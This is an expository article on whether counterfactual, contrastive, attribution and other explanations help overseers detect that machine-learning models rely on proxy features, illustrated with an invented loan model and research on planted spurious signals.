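# Whether explanations let overseers detect that a model relies on proxy features

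## Proxy features, explanations and what detection requires

Explainable AI is machine-learning research that tries to show people why a trained model produces its outputs. Much of its appeal is that it could help people supervise models. A model can do well on test data by using a feature that is merely correlated with the right answer, and people cannot detect this from its accuracy if the test data come from the same source as the training data. If an explanation showed the feature to the people responsible for the model, they could correct or withdraw the model. Whether they would notice the feature is an open empirical question.

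Take a model that recommends which applicants should get a small loan. Its developers left gender out of the data. The model does receive the name of each applicant's college, and it gives lower scores to people who attended women's colleges. A loan officer goes through the recommendations one at a time and can override any of them. To notice the problem she would have to see that the college lowered the score, know that the college admits only women, and connect the two. (The case follows an experiment that Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, ran with a deliberately biased model.)

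Such a bias can arise without anyone intending it. Suppose that in the lender's records 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women repaid on time, perhaps because earlier loan officers gave women worse terms. Graduates of a women's college will then have a repayment rate of about 40 per cent, and graduates of a college with equal numbers of men and women about 50 per cent, even if the colleges themselves make no difference. An algorithm that minimises its errors will pick up the ten-point gap. Researchers therefore have little faith in just hiding the sensitive attribute, as Tschantz (2022) notes in *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, a survey of definitions, because the algorithm can reconstruct it from its other inputs.

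Real systems have come close to the loan case. Amazon spent years on a recruiting tool that, according to Fortune (2018), gave lower scores to graduates of two women-only colleges. Amazon edited the software to ignore the offending terms, but people familiar with the project told Reuters this did not guarantee that the tool wouldn't discriminate in other ways (Arab News, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). In lending, the Massachusetts Attorney General objected to the student-loan company Earnest's use of the average default rate at an applicant's college. This variable allegedly made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be refused or given worse terms, ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports. Earnest agreed in a settlement to drop the variable, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The law firm Ballard Spahr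 says Earnest did not admit the claims.

### What makes a feature a proxy

A proxy feature is one that a model uses because it correlates with the quantity or attribute of interest, although it is not a legitimate basis for the output. Correlation alone is much too broad a criterion. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for the sickle-cell allele. The result correlates with race, but a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia has a medical reason to use it, so it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race in that model.

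People therefore have to judge whether a model's use of a feature is legitimate. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) formalise this. A program can find the places where a model uses a correlate of race, but an outside "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person or a body of rules, decides whether each use is acceptable. That decision can be disputed. In the Earnest case, the Attorney General objected to the use of a college's default rate, even though it is plausibly related to credit risk.

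Some proxies are shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but have no real connection with the task. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example, in which an engineer receives a model that detects knee arthritis from X-rays using a hospital's tag in the image. The model's accuracy should fall sharply at a hospital whose X-rays lack the tag.

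The women's college stands in for a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as gender or race on which the decision should not depend. It may keep predicting repayment quite well in new data because the inequality behind the correlation also exists outside the training set. Testing on new data may therefore never reveal that a model relies on the college, although it will eventually reveal reliance on the hospital tag.

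Models that act in an environment can also learn a proxy for the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, so an observer could not have determined from the agent's training record which goal it had learned.

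### Reliance: change the feature and watch the output

A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its outputs in a systematic direction. This is easy to test for the loan model by replacing the women's college on an application with a co-educational one, keeping everything else the same, and running the model again.

Datta and colleagues define the minimal version formally. In a model *f*(*x*, *y*), where *x* is the feature in question and *y* stands for all the other inputs, *x* has influence if *f*(*x*₁, *y*) ≠ *f*(*x*₂, *y*) for some values *x*₁, *x*₂ and *y*. One such case is enough, so the condition is very easy to meet. Tschantz points out that some learning algorithms make slight use of almost every feature they get, so an auditor also has to look at the size of the effect. Adebayo and colleagues measure it with a "spurious score". They take images that lack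 the tag and that the model does not assign to the tag's class, add the tag, and measure how often the model switches to that class. They treat the model as reliant on the tag if the score is above 0.85, and as normal if the score is below 0.1 for every class and every signal they tested.

Comparing acceptance rates between groups is no substitute for this test. Graduates of women's colleges might ask for larger loans, which would lower their acceptance rate even if the model ignored the college. The comparison can also miss a proxy that the model does use. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that uses zip codes to infer race and hides this by offering loans to people who are unlikely to want one. Race and acceptance then no longer correlate, although the bank still bases its decisions on race.

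Because the definition involves changing the proxy "alone", it misses cases where the proxy affects the output through other features. For example, suppose a loan model reads membership of an alumnae association but never reads the college. Changing the college field would not change any output, even though the college determines who can join. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) therefore uses a wider test, which intervenes on the proxy and lets the features that depend on it change too. The narrow test works best where researchers have planted the feature themselves and know how it enters the model.

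### One refusal, five explanations

Suppose the loan model adds up points and accepts any applicant whose total is at least zero. An applicant gets +0.6 for full-time employment, −0.4 for requesting $12,000 and −0.5 for having attended a women's college. Her total is −0.3, so the model refuses her. A co-educational college would have earned +0.1 instead, each $1,000 off the loan would have added 0.1, and her state of residence doesn't affect the total. These figures are invented, but they allow the main kinds of explanation to be compared on the same case.

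| Kind of explanation | What it gives the overseer | For this refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | A small change to the input that would have changed the output | With a co-educational college, the model would have accepted her. |
| Contrastive | An answer to "why this output rather than that one?", from the differences between the case and a comparison case or outcome | The model accepted another full-time employee who asked for $12,000; he attended a co-educational college. |
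| Feature attribution | A score for each part of the input | Employment +0.6, college −0.5, loan amount −0.4 |
| Concept-based | How far the output depends on a concept that a person has named or a program has found | The concept "women's institution" pushes scores towards refusal. |
| Example-based | Past cases that shaped or resemble this one | The training cases with most influence here were late payers from women's colleges. |

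A true counterfactual that changes only the college is in effect a reliance test on this one application, and it shows that the output changed. It covers only this application, and the same refusal has other true counterfactuals. The model would also have accepted her if she had asked for $9,000, and a loan officer who reads only that learns nothing about the college. Which counterfactual the officer sees depends on how the software searches for one. If an applicant's total were −2, the college would lower her score by the same 0.6 points, but she would get no counterfactual about the college alone because regaining those points would not bring her to zero.

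Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap, and people often use the terms loosely. They overlap completely when the question concerns one applicant and two outcomes, since a counterfactual naturally answers "why did the model refuse her rather than accept her?" They differ when the comparison is with somebody else. A counterfactual compares an application with an altered copy of itself, whereas a contrastive explanation can compare it with a real second application, and real applicants tend to differ in several respects at once. If the man in the table also lived in another state, a bare list of differences would include the state, even though it earns no points, and someone would still have to change the items one by one to find out which mattered. But a well-matched pair can reveal the role of the college where a counterfactual search would have returned the loan amount.

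Another difference arises when a model has more than two possible outputs. If a model sorts X-rays into arthritis, fracture and healthy, a counterfactual may be just the first change found that yields any other label. The question "why arthritis rather than fracture?" specifies the other label in advance, and the answer may involve quite different parts of the image.

### Four steps to detection

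An overseer judges whether a model is fit for use, as an auditor does, or whether to follow one of its outputs, as a loan officer does. An auditor can learn more from the same explanations. A low score for one college looks unremarkable to a loan officer reviewing one refusal, but an auditor reviewing a thousand refusals would find it hard to miss that every women's college gets that low score.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide the monitoring of AI systems into the availability of information, its detection and its interpretation, and add that overseers must then be able to intervene. Their framework covers oversight of every sort. Narrowed to proxy features and explanations, it suggests four steps:

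1. The explanation shows the feature.
2. The overseer notices it.
3. The overseer recognises it as a proxy.
4. The overseer acts on it.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. The $9,000 counterfactual does not show the college. A bar chart of attributions does, but perhaps as one bar among a dozen, and the officer may focus on the loan amount instead. If she notices the college, she still has to know that Bryn Mawr admits only women, which is not clear from the name. Otherwise she may assume the low score reflects the quality of the teaching. Recognition therefore requires knowledge that the explanation does not contain, though this is less of an obstacle when the bar is labeled "gender". An officer who understands all of this may still lack the authority or confidence to override the model.

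The opposite error is a false alarm, where an overseer judges that the model relies on a feature when it does not. Datta and colleagues describe a bank's model that uses zip codes, but the ones it favours are suburbs that, taken together, have no association with race. An overseer who sees "zip code" in an explanation, and has heard that zip codes stand in for race, could easily conclude wrongly that this model relies on race. Explanations themselves can also be wrong in this way. Adebayo and colleagues found that feature attributions sometimes pointed to a planted signal in models that did not use it.

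False alarms matter when interpreting an experiment. If two overseers each review ten loan models, five of which rely on the college, one might reject all ten while the other rejects four of the faulty models and one of the sound ones. A study that included only the faulty models would score the first overseer five out of five and the second four, even though the first did not distinguish faulty models from sound ones. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) addresses this problem with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, meaning how well people distinguish faulty outputs from sound ones, from response bias, their general readiness to report a fault. An explanation that merely made people more suspicious would increase the number of faults they caught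 without improving their sensitivity.

Studies need to measure the four steps separately because success at one does not guarantee success at the next. When the model in the experiment by Goyal and colleagues used gender openly, participants who saw feature attributions were better at recognising its unfairness but accepted fewer women than participants who saw none. If participants had been asked only whether the model was fair, the explanations would have looked successful. Measuring only decisions can also mislead, because a loan officer who distrusts all software might override refusals indiscriminately, and so accept more women, without having noticed the college. To tell such cases apart, researchers have to ask people, for both sound and faulty models, which features they think drove the output and whether they consider those features acceptable, and then record what they decide.

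## What counterfactual and contrastive explanations can reveal in principle

Whether a counterfactual or contrastive explanation reveals that a model relies on a proxy feature depends on how the software generates the explanation. For a simple model, a reader can work this out by hand.

### How software finds a counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) set out the standard formulation in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to give people turned down by an automated system a usable reason for the decision without explaining the model's inner workings.

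Let *f* be the trained model, *x* the refused application and *y*′ the output the applicant hoped for. The software searches for an altered application *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered application is from the desired output. The second, *d*, measures how much the application has changed. λ sets how much reaching the target matters compared with staying close to the original, and Wachter and colleagues raise it step by step until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′. The procedure resembles training, but it adjusts the input instead of the model's weights.

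For *d* they suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how far people's values typically are from the median, and adding up the results. A change in a feature that varies a lot between people therefore adds less to *d* than an equal change in one that varies little. Using absolute changes rather than squared ones also tends to concentrate the change in one or two features, which keeps the explanation short.

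This set-up allows an inference about discrimination, but only in one direction. Suppose the nearest *x*′ changes an applicant's race. Changing the race back would reduce the distance, so if the output stayed the same, the search would have returned that version instead. The output must therefore depend on race, at least for this applicant. Wachter and colleagues accordingly say that counterfactuals can provide evidence that a protected attribute affects a decision, and the same reasoning applies to a proxy such as attendance at a women's college. They stress that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. The inference also assumes that the search has found the true minimum. Because searches can get stuck, Wachter and colleagues start each one from several random points and keep the best result.

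They illustrate this with data on American law students. A small neural network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam. The software looks for changes that would bring a student's predicted grade to the average. For the two Black students among the five examples, the counterfactual raised the LSAT score and changed the student's race to white. For the three white students, it changed only the LSAT score. Someone who read only the white students' explanations would not have learned that the network used race.

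### A proxy that never appears

Now take a loan model with just two inputs. The figures are again invented.

score = income in units of $10,000 − 1.5 if the applicant attended a women's college − 5

The model accepts anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant who earns $60,000 and went to a women's college scores 6 − 1.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the model rejects her. She would score exactly 0 if she earned $5,000 more, and 1 if she had gone to a co-educational college instead.

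Which of these two counterfactuals is nearer depends on how one weighs a change in income against a change of college. Suppose a $20,000 change in income and a change of college each count as one unit of distance. The extra income is then 0.25 units away and the other college 1 unit away, so the software reports that the model would have accepted her with an income of $65,000. This is true, but it omits the college, which hurts her application as much as earning $15,000 less would.

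An auditor would not learn that the model uses the college by reading more of these explanations, even the nearest counterfactual for every refusal it ever issued. One unit of distance adds 2 points if it changes income and only 1.5 if it changes the college, so the nearest counterfactual changes income for every applicant.

If $10,000 counted as one unit instead, the college would appear in the explanation of every women's college graduate who earned less than $55,000. Some graduates' nearest counterfactuals include the college when a unit is worth less than $15,000, the size of the penalty, and none do when it is worth more. Our applicant is only $5,000 short, so her explanation would include her college only if a unit were worth less than $5,000.

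The model does not determine how much change in one feature should count as equal to a given change in another. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) lists four assumptions that make such explanations look more objective than they are, including that the spread of the training data is enough to put different features on a common scale. The law-school example shows how much scaling affects the result. When Wachter and colleagues used plain squared differences, the software barely changed the exam scores but moved two students' grade averages to −1.6 and 8.4, because grades run on a much smaller scale than exam scores.

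Their recommended formula can fail on yes-or-no features. If fewer than half of the applicants went to a women's college, the median absolute deviation of that feature is zero, and the formula divides by zero. Somebody then has to choose the penalty for changing the college, and that choice determines whether the proxy can ever appear in an explanation.

A model that does not rely on the proxy could give the applicant the same explanation. If a second lender's model ignored colleges and accepted anyone who earns at least $65,000, its nearest counterfactual for her would also be an income $5,000 higher. An overseer who saw only this explanation could not tell which of the two models had rejected her.

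Many methods hide proxies more directly, by limiting which features the search may change. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) describes how designers prefer features that people can change. Asking for a smaller loan, for example, is better advice than repairing a long-standing bad credit rating. This preference makes sense for applicants, but it excludes many of the features that an overseer should worry about, because nobody can change which college they attended or protected attributes such as race. An auditor would need to turn this filter off to include those features in the search.

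Showing several different counterfactuals partly solves this problem. Wachter and colleagues recommend doing so, and suggest using the different minima their search finds. If the software had to return one counterfactual for each feature that can flip the decision alone, our applicant would see both the $5,000 and the co-educational college. Every women's college graduate earning between $50,000 and $65,000 would also see both kinds of counterfactual. Below $50,000, changing the college doesn't flip the decision without extra income, so the software would have to include combinations of changes.

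Barocas and colleagues point out that a lender who hands out many varied counterfactuals eventually risks revealing the whole model, and that firms are unlikely to accept this. The objection is weaker when the overseer works for the lender. An auditor might still prefer an explanation of the whole model to many individual ones, but according to *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), nearly all existing counterfactual explainers belong to a single formal family, which explains one input at a time.

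### The choice of comparison case

Suppose the same model accepted a man who earns $55,000 and went to a co-educational college. His score is 5.5 − 5 = 0.5. He earns less than the woman it refused, so income cannot explain why it accepted him and not her, and the college is the only other difference.

The overseer has to assume here that the model is monotonic in income, meaning that a higher income never lowers the score. Barocas and colleagues count monotonicity, too, among the hidden assumptions. People take it for granted, but complicated models need not be monotonic. The contrast therefore gives her a strong suspicion, which she can confirm by changing the college on the woman's application and running the model again.

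Comparing the refused woman with a different accepted applicant would have suggested something else. The table lists four accepted applicants and their distances from her at the original rate of $20,000 per unit.

| Accepted applicant | Score | Distance | How the applicant differs from her | Natural conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $55,000, co-educational college | 0.5 | 1.25 | Earns less, other type of college | The college counts |
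| $60,000, co-educational college | 1.0 | 1 | Other type of college | The college counts |
| $75,000, co-educational college | 2.5 | 1.75 | Earns more, other type of college | Either could be the reason |
| $70,000, women's college | 0.5 | 0.5 | Earns more | Income counts |

Software that picked the most similar accepted applicant would choose the last one, and the comparison would again not reveal the college's role. A comparison can expose a proxy only if the accepted applicant differs in the proxy and is no stronger in other respects.

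American lenders already have to make such a choice. Credit law requires them to give a refused applicant specific reasons, in practice no more than four. The official guidance, which Barocas and colleagues discuss, suggests choosing the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of people who only just passed or of all applicants.

Suppose the people who only just passed earn $54,000 on average, and one in ten went to a women's college. The applicant earns more than they do, but she scores −1.5 on the college factor against their average of −0.15, so the college is the main reason for the refusal. Suppose also that all applicants earn $80,000 on average, again with one in ten from a women's college. Compared with them, she is 2 points behind on income and 1.35 behind on the college, so income is the main reason and the college is second.

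Either method would list the college, which the nearest counterfactual did not. According to Barocas and colleagues, a counterfactual gives the applicant useful advice but may not tell her which other features counted against her, whereas principal reasons serve more to justify the decision. Principal reasons are vaguer, though. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying how or why it counted against the applicant, and could presumably write "college attended" in the same way. It is also unclear whether lenders use the two methods.

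The interest in contrastive explanations owes much to Tim Miller, who brought ideas about explanation from the social sciences into AI research. *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) draws on his work to put questions about fairness in contrastive form. But whoever runs the software still chooses the comparison case, the distance measure and the permitted changes, so a lender can make explanations misleading without stating anything false.

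### Changing a gender that the model never sees

Even if the explanation shows the college, it does not show gender, so it seems more direct to ask whether the model would have accepted the applicant if she had been a man.

Changing "female" to "male" in an applicant's record and rerunning the model cannot reveal whether it relies on proxies for gender if the model doesn't receive that field, because the output cannot change. Every model without a gender input passes this test, including one that rejects all graduates of women's colleges. In *Counterfactual Fairness*, Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017) call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness" and find it inadequate.

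Their own criterion carries the change through to everything that the attribute causes. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the person's other recorded features, *U* the unrecorded background factors that shape them, and *Ŷ* the model's output. The model is counterfactually fair if, for every person, every output *y* and every value *a*′ that the attribute could take,

P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*A* ← *a*′) = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

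Both sides describe the same person, with features *x* and attribute *a*. On the right, *A* takes another value, and the features that depend on *A* change with it. The distribution of outputs must stay the same.

Calculating the right-hand side takes three steps. We first infer our applicant's background factors, such as her ability and her family's finances, from her record. We then set her gender to male, and finally recompute whatever gender influences while keeping the background factors fixed. As a man she would have gone to a co-educational college, so her score rises from −0.5 to 1. If men with her background also earn $5,000 more in the causal model, it rises to 1.5. The model would have accepted her with either of these higher scores, so it is not counterfactually fair.

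An example from Kusner and colleagues shows that the simple test can go wrong in both directions. A car insurer wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group also like red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. In a simplified version, let *A* be 1 for members of the group and 0 for others, let *U* be aggressiveness, and let *X* = *A* + *U* be how much a driver likes red cars.

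- An insurer that sets premiums in proportion to *X* overcharges the group. Changing *A* alone has no effect on the premium, because *A* is not an input, so the unfair model passes the simple test.
- An insurer that also knows *A* can base premiums on *X* − *A*, which equals *U*, and charge only for aggressiveness. Changing *A* alone now alters the premium, so the fair model fails the simple test. If the change carries through to *X* as well, the two effects cancel and the premium stays the same.

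The better test requires a causal model, which somebody has to supply and others may dispute. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) objects that one must first decide which counterfactual worlds to consider and what makes one of them close to the actual world. This is the same problem as choosing a distance measure, but here running the model cannot settle the answer.

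Counterfactual fairness is also stricter than a ban on proxies. Suppose a lender looks only at income and accepts anyone who earns at least $50,000. It refuses a woman who earns $48,000. If men with her background earn $5,000 more, she would have got the loan as a man, so the lender fails the test even though most people would call income a legitimate basis for lending. Kusner and colleagues show that the simplest way to pass is to use only features that the protected attribute does not influence. They also mention variants that allow the attribute to affect decisions through chosen causal paths, but choosing those paths requires the same judgement about legitimacy that any definition of a proxy needs.

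*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (2022) goes further and argues that counterfactual fairness is roughly equivalent to demographic parity, meaning equal acceptance rates between groups. If that is right, an overseer who applies the criterion learns little more than she would from comparing acceptance rates. Even if the two criteria differ more than the paper claims, the test shows only whether gender affects the decision by some route, and she would still have to find out that the route runs through the college.

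Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Fair Opportunity*, connect proxies to the protected attribute without a causal model. They train a second classifier to predict a person's gender from the features that the decision model receives. For each refused applicant, they generate counterfactuals that the decision model would accept and use the classifier to predict the gender of each one. If the women's counterfactuals are often classified as male, while the men's are still classified as male, then getting accepted involves changing towards features that the classifier associates with men. They measure the percentage of counterfactuals whose predicted gender changes, which should be equal for both groups if the model is fair.

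This would reveal the college's link to gender even to an overseer who had never heard of the college. But any weaknesses in the counterfactuals used would carry over to the result. In the loan example, a set of counterfactuals that only raised income would not test the effect of the college. And if income helps the classifier predict gender, pay rises will count as changes of gender, so a lender that uses only income could look biased.

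### An impossibility theorem for feature attribution

Feature attribution would have shown that the model in the loan example used the applicant's college. SHAP, one of the most widely used methods, measures each feature's contribution against a baseline, typically the training data. If applicants earn $80,000 on average and one in ten attended a women's college, SHAP gives our applicant −2 for income and −1.35 for the college. The total, −3.35, is the difference between her score of −0.5 and the average score of 2.85. The contributions are this clear because the model adds up its inputs.

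For more flexible models the scores can be worthless as a guide to what the model would do if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove this for every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone.

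SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another common method, provided that the model is smooth enough.

The theorem concerns an overseer who sees only the scores and wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one feature from its present value. For example, she might want to distinguish models that ignore the feature from models in which it lowers the output. The theorem assumes that the feature is continuous and that part of the baseline lies outside the small interval she is interested in. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave in any given way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it, as neural networks of reasonable size can be.

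Under these assumptions, whatever rule she uses to turn scores into verdicts,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is an overseer's chance of catching a model that responds to the feature, and specificity is her chance of clearing a model that does not, each measured on the model for which that chance is lowest. The two add up to at most 1, a total she could also reach by tossing a coin.

The proof constructs two models that differ in the respect she cares about but get the same score. One example of a continuous proxy is the default rate at an applicant's college, the variable in the Earnest case. Her college has a rate of 12 per cent, and the baseline is a college with 6 per cent. One model ignores the rate. The other subtracts 0.2 points for each percentage-point increase around 12 per cent, but its curve bends between 6 and 12 per cent so that both rates earn the same number of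 points. If both models add up the points from each input, a complete and linear method scores the rate by the difference in points between 12 and 6 per cent, which is zero for both models. The general proof does the same for any two behaviours and any score. It leaves the curve near the applicant unchanged and tilts a straight piece further away until the average over the baseline reaches the value needed for that score.

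Because training may rarely produce such contrived curves, Bilodeau and colleagues also trained neural networks on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, and checked whether the scores identified the features to which the output was most sensitive. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Methods that use only the model's behaviour close to the input, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. On images, no method was clearly better than guessing. However, the image test treated every pixel as a separate feature, whereas an overseer checking for a hospital tag would examine a whole patch.

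The theorem does not cover the women's college itself, which is a yes-or-no feature. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the result to extend to discrete features only if they take more than a few values. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. This affects proxies in particular, because a proxy is by definition correlated with something else. Of two equally accurate loan models, one might rely on the college and the other on membership of its alumnae association.

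Neither result rules out counterfactuals. The software obtains a counterfactual by running the model on *x*′, so the statement about *x*′ is true even if the model behaves strangely on other inputs. If a retrained model relies on the alumnae association instead of the college, a new query will show that.

Bilodeau and colleagues themselves recommend direct queries and calculate what they cost. Suppose an overseer wants to know whether moving a feature by up to δ can change the output by at least ε, and she knows that the output never changes more than *L* times as fast as the feature. If she tries *n* random values, she never raises a false alarm, and she catches a model that does respond with probability

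1 − (1 − 2ε/(*L*δ))ⁿ

If the output changes by 1 per cent within a 5 per cent change in the feature, and *L* = 1, she has a 92 per cent chance with five runs of the model. The number of runs she needs grows exponentially with the number of features she has to vary together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that she needs roughly 20,000 runs for a chance of over 90 per cent.

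An overseer can test whether a model relies on the women's college by running each application once more with the college changed. But if she only receives the nearest counterfactual, somebody else has chosen the query. She is in much the same position as a reader of attribution scores, because the biased lender and the one that ignores colleges both give her the same sentence about $5,000. Even if she can run the model herself, she has to think of changing the college, and an engineer who has never noticed the hospital's tag on the X-rays will not think of removing it.

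## Tests on models with planted proxies, without human judges

Researchers plant a hospital tag in training images to test whether an explanation could draw an engineer's attention to a tag she has never noticed. They add the tag to the images of one class, train a model, and confirm with a reliance test that the model uses it. They also train a model that does not rely on the tag. Because they know which model is faulty, they can check whether the explanations differ as they should. Nobody has to read the explanations, so these experiments test only the first step in detection, which is whether the explanation shows the feature.

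### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The usual reference point is an experiment by Adebayo and colleagues. In one task, a neural network sorts X-rays of children's hands into five age groups. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. In other versions they planted vertical stripes or blurred the background, and they repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted models with a spurious score above 0.85 as faulty and models with a score below 0.1 as sound, then compared the two groups.

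Most of their measurements concern feature attribution, which for images produces a heat map of the pixels that contributed to the output. They compared heat maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and unrelated ones close to 0. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the average scores of four attribution methods for the tag on hand X-rays:

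| Measure | Heat maps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Faulty model on tagged images, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal ("cause for concern") | Faulty and sound model, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound model, both on tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
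| False alarm against the ideal map | Sound model on tagged images, and the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The known-signal measure covers the case where an engineer already suspects the tag and picks tagged X-rays to inspect. High scores are good here, and all four methods marked the tag, but they also marked it when explaining the sound model, which ignores it. With plain gradients, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 against the ideal map and the sound model's scored 0.56, so the engineer would have little basis for telling the two models apart. On the dog photographs, the sound model scored higher than the faulty one, at 0.76 and 0.71. A heat map that highlights the tag is therefore weak evidence that the model uses it.

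The unknown-signal measure applies to an engineer who has never thought about tags and happens to inspect X-rays without one. A high score is bad because it means the faulty model's heat maps look like those of a sound model, so they can't alert her to the fault. Guided Backprop comes close to this, with a score of 0.75.

The other three methods score between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak similarity on Adebayo and colleagues' scale, so the heat maps do change when the model is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues still conclude that these methods fail to reveal an unknown signal, and there are reasons to agree. The engineer has only one model and no sound model to compare it with. Even if she had one, two sound models trained from different random starting points might also produce different maps, and none of the measures shows how much they would differ. Heat maps also can't highlight the tag on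 X-rays that don't have one.

The researchers also tested TCAV, a concept-based method in which the user defines each concept with example images. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it gave fewer false alarms than the heat maps. When they supplied only ordinary clinical concepts, its results for the faulty and sound models did not differ significantly. They also tested an example-based method, which ranks training images by their influence on an output. It returned more images with the planted signal, including the blur, when the model was faulty. But the engineer would have had to start from an image that contained the signal.

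The heat maps and TCAV failed to detect the model's reliance on blur, even when the researchers knew about it. This is probably partly because heat maps show location. They can highlight a background, but they can't show that its blurriness matters rather than some object in it. That can't be the whole reason, since TCAV doesn't depend on location and still struggled when it was given blur as a concept.

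### A trained classifier in place of the reader

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues dispute these measures in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022). One objection is that each type of explanation needs its own similarity calculation, so nobody can compare a score for heat maps with a score for training examples. They demonstrated this with artificial explanations built to behave ideally. The ideal heat maps scored 0.99 on the false-alarm measure and the ideal training examples scored 0, although both carried about the same amount of information about whether the model was faulty.

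They also tested the measures on heat maps of pure noise. These scored 0.965 for a known signal, close to the 1.000 that the ideal maps scored. This seems to conflict with Adebayo and colleagues' finding that two images of random noise have almost no similarity, so the two teams may have calculated the index differently. The objection about units doesn't depend on whether they did.

Cardozo and colleagues replaced the similarity scores with a trained classifier in place of a human reader, much as some work on reward functions uses simulated judges. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound models on simple pictures of shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind, labeled as faulty or sound, and then tested it on explanations from the remaining 60 models. Its accuracy on this test is the Explainer Divergence Score. A score of 0.5 is no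 better than guessing and suggests that the explanations contain no usable information about the fault.

The scores were well above that. Training examples scored 0.89 for a small square in the corner of the image, 0.88 for a stripe and 0.80 for noise spread over the whole image. Heat maps scored between 0.72 and 0.83, and concept-based explanations between 0.71 and 0.74. The classifier often succeeded even on images without the signal. For example, heat maps scored 0.90 for untouched images from the class that went with the stripe. These explanations thus contained the evidence that Adebayo and colleagues' engineer lacked, at least for simple shapes, but Cardozo and colleagues conclude that people often cannot perceive it.

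The classifier had a large advantage over any engineer, though. It was trained on 140 models already known to be faulty or sound, and the faulty ones all relied on the same signal as those in the test. An overseer who had such a collection would already know what to look for. The score also measures only whether the classifier can detect that a model is faulty, not whether it can identify the square or the stripe.

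### Counterfactual X-rays

Neither team tested counterfactuals, which could in principle show what a heat map cannot. If the label changed when the background was sharpened and nothing else in the image was altered, the model must have responded to the blur. It is difficult to build software that alters one property of a realistic image without changing the rest.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) presents a generator that attempts this. It takes a patient's chest X-ray and produces the image the same patient might have had under other conditions, such as standing instead of lying down. Patients with severe pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, are less mobile, so hospitals more often X-ray them lying down. A classifier could therefore learn to use the patient's position as a shortcut, treating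 lying down as a sign of fluid.

Xing and colleagues trained classifiers at ten levels of artificial correlation between view and effusion. They then had the generator switch the view of each X-ray and counted how often the classifier changed its answer about effusion. The rate rose from 11 per cent with no planted bias to 47 per cent at the highest level, closely following the order of the bias levels (rank correlation 0.94). The classifiers' AUC on real images, a performance measure on which guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1, stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so someone who saw only those figures would have had little reason to suspect the models that relied most on view. The rate also falls when the reliance is removed. When Xing and colleagues added view-switched images to the training data, the rate under the strongest bias was 11.5 per cent, compared with 59.3 per cent for the untreated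 model in that comparison.

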